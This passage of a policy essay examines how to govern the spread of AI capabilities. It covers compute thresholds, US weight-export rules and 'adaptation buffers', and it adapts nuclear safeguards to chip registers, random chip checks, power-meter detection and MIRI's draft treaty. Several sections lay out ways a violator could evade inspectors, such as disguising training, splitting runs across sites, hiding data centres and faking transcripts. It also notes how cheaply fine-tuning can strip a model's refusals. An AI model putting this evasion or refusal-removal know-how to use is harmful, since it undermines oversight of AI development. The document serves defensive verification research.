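The first pair fits the estimate of nearly threefold a year, or slightly more given DeepSeek-V3's higher score. The other two suggest much faster progress, but they are weak evidence. Epoch AI calls its compute figure for Grok 4 speculative, some of that compute improved Grok 4 only a little, and the later models may have learned partly from other companies' models. Still, Epoch AI estimates that all three later models took less than 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute threshold in the EU's AI Act, although each matched or beat a model that reached it.

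Prices fall even faster. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a fixed score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell five- to tenfold a year. That drop reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers as well as better algorithms, so it overstates the effect of algorithms alone. It also measures the cost of running models, which a training threshold does not cover.

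Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether a compute threshold should catch every model with a certain dangerous ability or only the leading models, because a fixed number won't do either for long. To catch every model with that ability, the threshold has to fall to about a third of its level each year, and within a few years it will cover a great many harmless models made by small companies and universities. To catch only the leading models, it has to rise as they use more compute, and it will miss models that reach older dangerous abilities with less compute.

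### A rule that followed the open models

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department issued its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which included many rules on chips and the first export controls on model weights. Companies would generally need a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one, so the threshold would rise automatically as open-weight models improved.

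The second exemption makes sense if a model's value depends on what else is available. A foreign buyer who can download a better model gains little from a weaker closed one, so requiring a licence would only burden the seller. By Epoch AI's figures, a typical leading model would have become exempt four to seven months after its release, without any change to the rule. Nuclear safeguards have no such mechanism because plutonium does not become obsolete.

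"Less powerful" is harder to apply to particular dangers. Kimi K3 outscores almost every model from 2025 on Epoch AI's index, yet it could not take full control in any of the 41 exploit tests. A closed model with a slightly lower overall score might be much better at hacking, and an exemption based on general ability would still cover it. A safer rule would exempt a closed model only when open models had caught up with it in every field that worried the regulator. That rule would need the same capability tests that evaluators find difficult.

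The exemption was never tested, because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework and told officials not to enforce it. The announcement came two days before companies had to start complying with most of the framework. The administration objected mainly that the rule was too complex, would hold back American companies and would strain relations with allies.

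### A deadline for society

If capabilities always spread within months, preparing for them may be more useful than trying to contain them. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made this case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The first model with a dangerous ability is expensive and belongs to one of a few companies, but later the cost falls and the ability spreads. She calls the time before the ability spreads an "adaptation buffer" and argues that governments should use it to strengthen defences. Stopping the spread altogether would take ever more intrusive controls as the necessary computing became cheaper.

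AISI has adopted much the same idea, describing the lag in hacking ability as "preparation time" for defenders with access to the best closed models. Its tests also show how quickly costs can fall. On tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28.

The buffer can serve as a timeliness goal for society. The IAEA's version compares detection and response with conversion time. For a new AI capability the condition would be

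time to recognise the capability + time to adapt < capability lag

With a lag of six months and one month of testing, five months remain. This goal has an advantage over deadlines for detecting theft because it does not depend on catching a thief. The capability is assumed to be certain to spread, so the only question is whether hospitals, banks and software companies will be ready.

Five months is very little time for many defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a dispute about this. Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. His company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the breach by OpenAI's models. Henry Papadatos, of the AI safety group SaferAI, calls Delangue's claim overstated. He argues that a hospital cannot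 change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

Recent evidence favours Papadatos, at least for large and old computer systems. Linford (2026) reports in *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* that bank executives and the National Security Agency privately told Congress that rushed repairs of flaws found by AI had caused outages, which are among the harms an attacker might try to cause.

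Security fixes can also help attackers directly. Firefox's developers publish changes to its code before the update reaches users, and anyone who reads a fix closely can work out the flaw it corrects. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a free model, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. To counter this, software makers would have to deliver fixes sooner after writing them, or keep them secret until delivery.

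The buffer that gives society time to adapt also depends on the security of the weights. AISI's four to seven months is how long open developers need to catch up on their own. A thief who takes a leading model on its first day has no lag, and if he publishes it, neither does anyone else. Toner's approach therefore does not replace protection against theft.

A developer that keeps a powerful model to itself lengthens the buffer only if it tells the people who have to prepare. Otherwise, they start preparing only when the model or a rival's equivalent reaches the public, and the extra months are wasted. Anthropic's vetted access to Mythos is one way to use the extra months. It lets security teams look for flaws with the full model while the public has only the guarded version.

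For biological threats, a buffer of a few months is far too short if preparation begins when the dangerous model appears. Passing laws that require DNA companies to screen orders can take years, and so can building stocks of protective equipment. If a measure takes 24 months and the capability lag is six months, governments must begin 18 months before any model has the dangerous capability. They would have to act on forecasts, such as the trend in the index, and would sometimes pay to prepare for a danger that arrived late or not at all.

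## Applying the two goals to chips and training runs instead

Nobody can copy a model until its developer has trained it. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, which gives inspectors something physical to look at. Chips also have the properties that make accounting work for plutonium. Factories produce a known number of them, and inspectors can identify each one by its serial number. Each chip is in only one place at a time, so a stolen chip will be missing from its slot.

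Several researchers have therefore proposed applying the IAEA's two goals one stage earlier, to training. Inspectors would look for a forbidden training run instead of a theft. The significant quantity would be the amount of computing power such a run needs, and the deadline for detecting it would be the end of training.

### Keeping books on chips

The material balance equation can be applied to chips unchanged. If a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and ships out 500, inspectors should find 11,500. As with sealed fuel assemblies, any difference needs an explanation.

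In Krawec's version of the IAEA's inventory listing, data centres would confidentially send lists of their hardware to a central authority, because developers might refuse to publish them. The IAEA checks a plant's declarations against its own measurements and outside information such as trade data, and Krawec recommends the same cross-checking for AI.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors could keep a register of chips accurate. Every chip would have a unique identifier, and instruments on the factory's machines would count the chips produced. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random and ask to see those chips. Data centres would have to keep each chip for a minimum period after it arrived, so that an operator could not explain a missing chip by claiming it had left the day before.

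The register is easier to start because few factories make advanced chips. Brundage thinks chips are easier to monitor than nuclear supplies because the industry depends on one leading manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan, and one maker of the most advanced production machines, ASML in the Netherlands.

According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, analysts can trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. They could probably trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is more than 300 times the 3,000 or so chips that could train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in three months. The gap isn't evidence of diversion, since nobody has had to keep a register, and the missing chips are unlikely to be in one place. But if 3,000 chips counted as one significant quantity, an inspectorate would start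 with more than 300 significant quantities unaccounted for, compared with the 30 or so that Miller calculated for the plutonium plant at Rokkasho.

### How inspectors could recognise a forbidden run

An inventory shows where chips are but not what they are used for. The same chip can be used to answer customers' questions, simulate the climate or train a forbidden model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to find out afterwards what chips were used for.

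A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so each chip in a training run holds part of the weights. In Shavit's design, built-in software pauses each chip at random moments, copies its weights to the owner's storage and records a hash of them that the owner cannot alter. The timing must be random, because an owner who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights beforehand.

The owner also keeps a transcript of every training run, which records the data in the order used, the settings and a series of intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the recorded hashes. For each hash, the owner has to supply the transcript of the run that produced the hashed weights.

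The two sides test a transcript on a small group of computers that both trust, with no outside connection. These computers load one intermediate version of the model, repeat a short stretch of the training and check that the result is close to the next version. They can also check whether the run broke any rules. The inspectors see the results but not the data or the weights. They treat an owner's refusal to take part as a sign of guilt.

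Shavit presents this as a list of problems to solve. The hardest is recognising a false transcript, since other researchers had already fooled earlier tests of this kind and a government could spend a great deal on a good fake. Inspectors also need a reliable way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and some chips would have to be exempt until they have one.

The design covers only training. Shavit concedes that if somebody completes a forbidden run, "that model's weights may from then on be copied undetectably". People could also run the model on ordinary consumer chips. Inspectors therefore have to find the run before it ends.

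### How many chips to check

Suppose a share f of all chips took part in a forbidden run and each of them holds evidence of it. If inspectors check n chips at random, their chance of finding at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Each check misses with probability 1 − f, so all n miss with probability (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share of chips in the forbidden run | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 95% chance |
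|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 |

The 299 checks are enough whether the violator used 1,000 chips out of 100,000 or 100,000 out of 10 million, because both are 1% of the total. But if the number of chips in the world doubles, the same training run uses half as large a share of them, and inspectors need about twice as many checks to have the same chance of finding it.

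Shavit applied this reasoning worldwide, assuming 10 million chips, each about three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, and a violator who used its chips with perfect efficiency. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days would then need only about 1,300 chips, or 0.013% of the total. Each chip would record its weights about once every ten days, so 5% of those in the run would have recorded nothing after a month. For a 90% chance of detecting the run, inspectors would have to check about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year.

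If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Factories have since made about twice as many chips as Shavit assumed, which would double the work if all the chips were as fast as those in his example. Recruitment could also be difficult. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari note in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

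A violator gains little by using fewer chips for longer. With half the chips, each check is half as likely to find one, but the run takes twice as long, so inspectors make twice as many checks. Shavit calculates that spreading out a run this way raises the chance of escaping detection by less than 5%. A run that uses less total computation is much harder to find. Inspectors would need about 30 times as many checks to find a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, as to find one of 10²⁵ FLOP.

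### How often to check

The deadline follows from the length of the run:

training time = FLOP ÷ (chips × useful operations per second per chip)

At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, the times are:

| Training compute | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 years | 289 days | 29 days |

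A warning is timely only if the interval between inspections plus the time governments need to respond is shorter than the training time. If a response takes a week, inspectors looking for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on 10,000 chips have to check at least every three weeks. Monthly inspections, which would meet the IAEA's goal for separated plutonium, would be too infrequent. For the same run on 1,000 chips, inspections every nine months would be enough, but with little margin.

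Shavit's 232 inspectors would not meet this condition, because his calculation allows them up to 30 days after the run ends. A run's records also look the same as those of a permitted run until it passes the legal limit, so his guarantee covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit. Inspectors can get earlier warning by setting a lower limit for their own checks and inspecting chips continuously. Halving that limit would double the number of checks, to about 464,000 a year.

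Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative*, an article on the lessons of arms control, that if inspectors discover a forbidden run only after the model has been trained and copied, they have provided "information, not a warning".

Power meters may detect training runs sooner than inspectors' visits would. The chips in a training run work in step, so their power use follows a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) shows that a meter outside the chips can pick up this rhythm even when an operator hides the training among ordinary inference. This method detected most disguised runs within a day. The best disguise still went undetected after a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93% more computing to train an equally good model. On 10,000 chips, that disguise would lengthen a 29-day run to 56 days, which would give inspectors more time to find it.

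This is better than some specialists expected. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought it would probably be difficult to recognise training from power use if a government was trying to hide the training. The method works only at sites where inspectors have installed a meter, so it does not help with hidden data centres.

### The numbers in proposed agreements

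Baker (2023) defined a violation as using 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year, which at the speed assumed above comes to between 1.3 × 10²⁶ and 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. He asked whether inspection would remain practical if the world had 2.5 billion chips, far more than it has now. Inspectors would then need to make 58,000 to 580,000 checks a year for a 90% chance of detecting a violation. Baker estimates that the IAEA examines roughly 165,000 seals and items of material a year, so the workload would be similar in scale. But even the smallest violation he considered uses 13 times as much compute as the EU's threshold, and a yearly check would come too late for a run that lasted a month.

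Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set a lower quantity, thousands of chips used for several months. They do not fix a deadline. Their plan relies on six largely independent ways of checking:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors such as power meters
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
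- national intelligence

Each verification method would have to be able to detect every kind of violation on its own, so that if a cheat defeated one method, the others could still catch them. Baker and colleagues think cheats could probably evade the technical methods until researchers have done much more work on them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner, but they depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are.

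Baker and colleagues also noticed that a country could combine some undeclared computing at a known site with a small hidden data centre and stay under the limit at both. Cochran and Paine had raised the same problem about plutonium, which a state can take in small amounts from several plants. Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each kind of violation at half the total that matters.

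The most detailed numbers come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty that the United States and China would lead.

| Subject | Limit or deadline in MIRI's draft |
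|---|---|
| New training runs | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP; inspectors must approve those above 10²² |
| Further training of models made before the agreement | Banned above 10²³ FLOP |
| Groups of chips | Anything more powerful than 16 H100s must be at a declared, monitored site |
| First register of these groups | Within 120 days |
| Updates to the register | At least every 90 days |
| Moving chips | 14 days' notice, and approval |

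The limit on chips supports the limit on training. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A group of chips small enough to escape monitoring is therefore too slow for a banned training run, unless its owner secretly connects it to others.

The 90-day updates would be much too slow to stop a run that takes three days on 10,000 chips. The draft therefore requires American and Chinese inspectors at the site to approve each large run in writing before it starts. This is stricter than what the IAEA does at most nuclear plants, where inspectors visit from time to time.

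Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need further study, and made them easy to change. If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower the limits immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. The IAEA has kept its figure of 8 kg of plutonium for decades, but an AI agreement could not leave its limits unchanged for that long.

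### Hidden data centres and older chips

All these calculations assume that inspectors have a nearly complete list of chips. If a country trains a model at an undeclared data centre, random checks of declared chips will miss the training, just as the IAEA's checks of declared uranium missed Iraq's secret programme.

Large sites are hard to hide because of the electricity they use. Scher and Thiergart put the power needed by 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, and cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity of more than 10 megawatts. At the same power per chip, a site with 3,000 chips, enough to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in three months, would need only about 4 megawatts and would hardly stand out. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that hiding 100,000 H100s or their equivalent would be difficult, but that nobody can completely rule it out. Brundage similarly expects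 that inspectors could track the ten largest data centres, which cost billions of dollars each, but would find the thousand largest much harder to track.

The IAEA has mostly relied on others to find hidden sites. Baker (2023) counts four countries where the agency investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, it acted mainly or entirely on tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, it had special powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War. An AI inspectorate would probably depend on spies and whistleblowers too.

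Scher and Thiergart would focus more on tracking chips from the factory than on searching for buildings. That works well for new chips but does not account for those already sold. Shavit warned in 2023 that hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use, many without the security features his proposal needed, and that governments might not be able to find them. He expected these older chips to matter less as faster ones came out. Scher and colleagues disagree, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's chips.

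Scher and colleagues are right that old chips still matter if the limit on training compute is fixed. Ten thousand old H100s can carry out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a month however many newer chips exist, and better training methods make the resulting model more capable each year. Shavit's argument that old chips matter less over time holds if an agreement covers only the largest runs of the day, because old chips gradually become too slow for those runs.

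Inspectors could attach tamper-resistant monitoring devices to older chips, but only after someone has found the chips. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of these devices in less than two years.

### Training spread over many sites

If inspectors watched only the largest data centres, someone could evade them by splitting a training run among smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together. Six such sites could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP run in about ten days if the distance between them caused no delay.

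Splitting a training run across sites does not defeat random checks of individual chips. If the register is complete, 299 checks have the same chance of finding a run that uses 1% of all chips, whether those chips are in one building or fifty. Splitting does defeat the checks if separate inspectorates each cover one company or country and see only a small part of the run. Shavit proposes treating all owners as a single pool, though this takes many more checks and is realistic only for the largest runs.

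Inspectors could also limit how fast data moves between groups of chips. Chips that train a model together have to exchange changes to its weights, while chips that answer questions mostly send and receive text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside.

At two bytes per weight, one full set of changes to a trillion-weight model is 2 terabytes. Sending it over a connection limited to 10 Mbit/s would take more than 18 days, and a training run needs many thousands of such exchanges. The text that 128 chips generate for customers would usually fit easily within that limit. The same limit would also slow a thief who tried to copy the weights out. But engineers are finding ways to train with fewer and smaller exchanges, so the limit would have to stay well below what current methods need.

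### Better methods and existing models

Scher and colleagues assume that the computing power needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. To keep the same capability out of reach, the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three years. Inspectors would then have to monitor personal computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

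Their draft therefore also bans research that would make leading models more efficient. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so interviews and whistleblowers could help enforce the ban. But a single idea can greatly reduce the computing a model needs. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced it about sevenfold. Ideas are also as easy to copy as files, so the ban would face the same copying problem that counting chips was meant to avoid.

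Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit can last indefinitely. They would use inspections to follow the most advanced models, so that governments can understand and prepare for new dangerous capabilities before they spread. This is close to Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer, and it requires much less of inspectors than a permanent ban would.

Inspecting future training runs does nothing about models that already exist. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download some of these, and the draft limits how much further people can train them but not how they use them.

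The effect of the 10²³ FLOP limit depends on the kind of further training. Fine-tuning a trillion-weight model on 100 million tokens, more than enough to remove its refusals, takes about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, far below even the level at which inspectors have to be told. Restoring missing knowledge with 8.3 billion tokens would take about 5 × 10²² FLOP, which is under the limit but would need approval. DeepSeek's year of improvements to its V3 model took about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, nine times the limit. The rule would therefore hardly hinder a criminal misusing a stolen model, but it could prevent a state from keeping one up to date on monitored chips.

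The draft also lets anyone have up to 16 H100s without monitoring, which is enough to run a trillion-weight model. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once running a model is enough to cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control inference as well as training, with more intrusive inspections. In November 2025, they thought their proposal would be sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that progress in AI could make it less effective.

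### What inspectors would learn

In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. Daley uses the case to show that such numbers are political. Each figure reflected how much doubt a government would accept and how much spying it feared, not a scientific calculation. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

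Daley expects the same difficulty with AI. Suppose the United States and China agreed to declare all training runs above a certain size. To check the declarations, inspectors might want to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same information would also show how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

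A government that fears spying will give inspectors less information. That leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the other country can use this doubt to demand more access. Better technology does not necessarily help, because software that detects forbidden runs more reliably can also extract more information from harmless data. Even simple, repeated reports that a company has obeyed the rules might reveal how often it runs experiments.

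He proposes that the inspected side should be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Shavit's design has a similar aim and gives inspectors hashes and test results instead of the data itself. Daley doubts that anyone can fully separate evidence of compliance from other secrets, and he considers such methods unproven against a government's intelligence services.

Any agreement would still have to specify how large a hidden training run inspectors must be able to find, how quickly, and with what probability. The IAEA's advisers answered the same questions for plutonium with provisional guidelines, and Daley's account suggests that an AI agreement would need a similar compromise.

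### Who sends the inspectors, and what happens next

Some treaties let one government demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another country. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who studied 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 arms control treaties, point out that governments tend not to use this right when the suspected country has a powerful ally. They want a permanent monitoring network to collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services. Signs of unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation.

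MIRI's draft instead requires its council to approve any special inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Each could still use its own intelligence services, but a rule that triggered inspections automatically would be fairer to countries with limited intelligence services.

Automatic inspections need a low rate of false alarms. If each of 500 data centres had a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, inspectors would make about 25 unnecessary visits. This is a small number compared with the roughly 3,000 verification activities the IAEA carries out each year, but every visit might expose secrets.

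An automatic rule can send inspectors to a site but cannot make a government let them in. Brundage, who supports an IAEA for AI, drew this lesson from Iran during the bombing. The war happened even though few people doubted the agency's main findings. Inspectors can establish the facts, but governments must decide what to do about a country that will not follow the rules.

Governments need time to decide how to respond to a violation. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was meant to keep the country about a year away from having a bomb, so that diplomats could react if it changed course. Brundage thinks the equivalent period for AI might be months, but could be hours or even less for some dangerous changes, and that nobody knows yet. If a country openly carried out a forbidden training run, the period would depend on how many chips it had. With 100,000 chips, it could expel the inspectors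 and finish a run of 10²⁵ FLOP three days later.

More frequent inspections would not solve this. Cochran concluded the same about plutonium, so he wanted to limit who may hold it. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need ten years or more to rebuild. They decided to let countries keep chips under monitoring so that people could keep using existing AI models.
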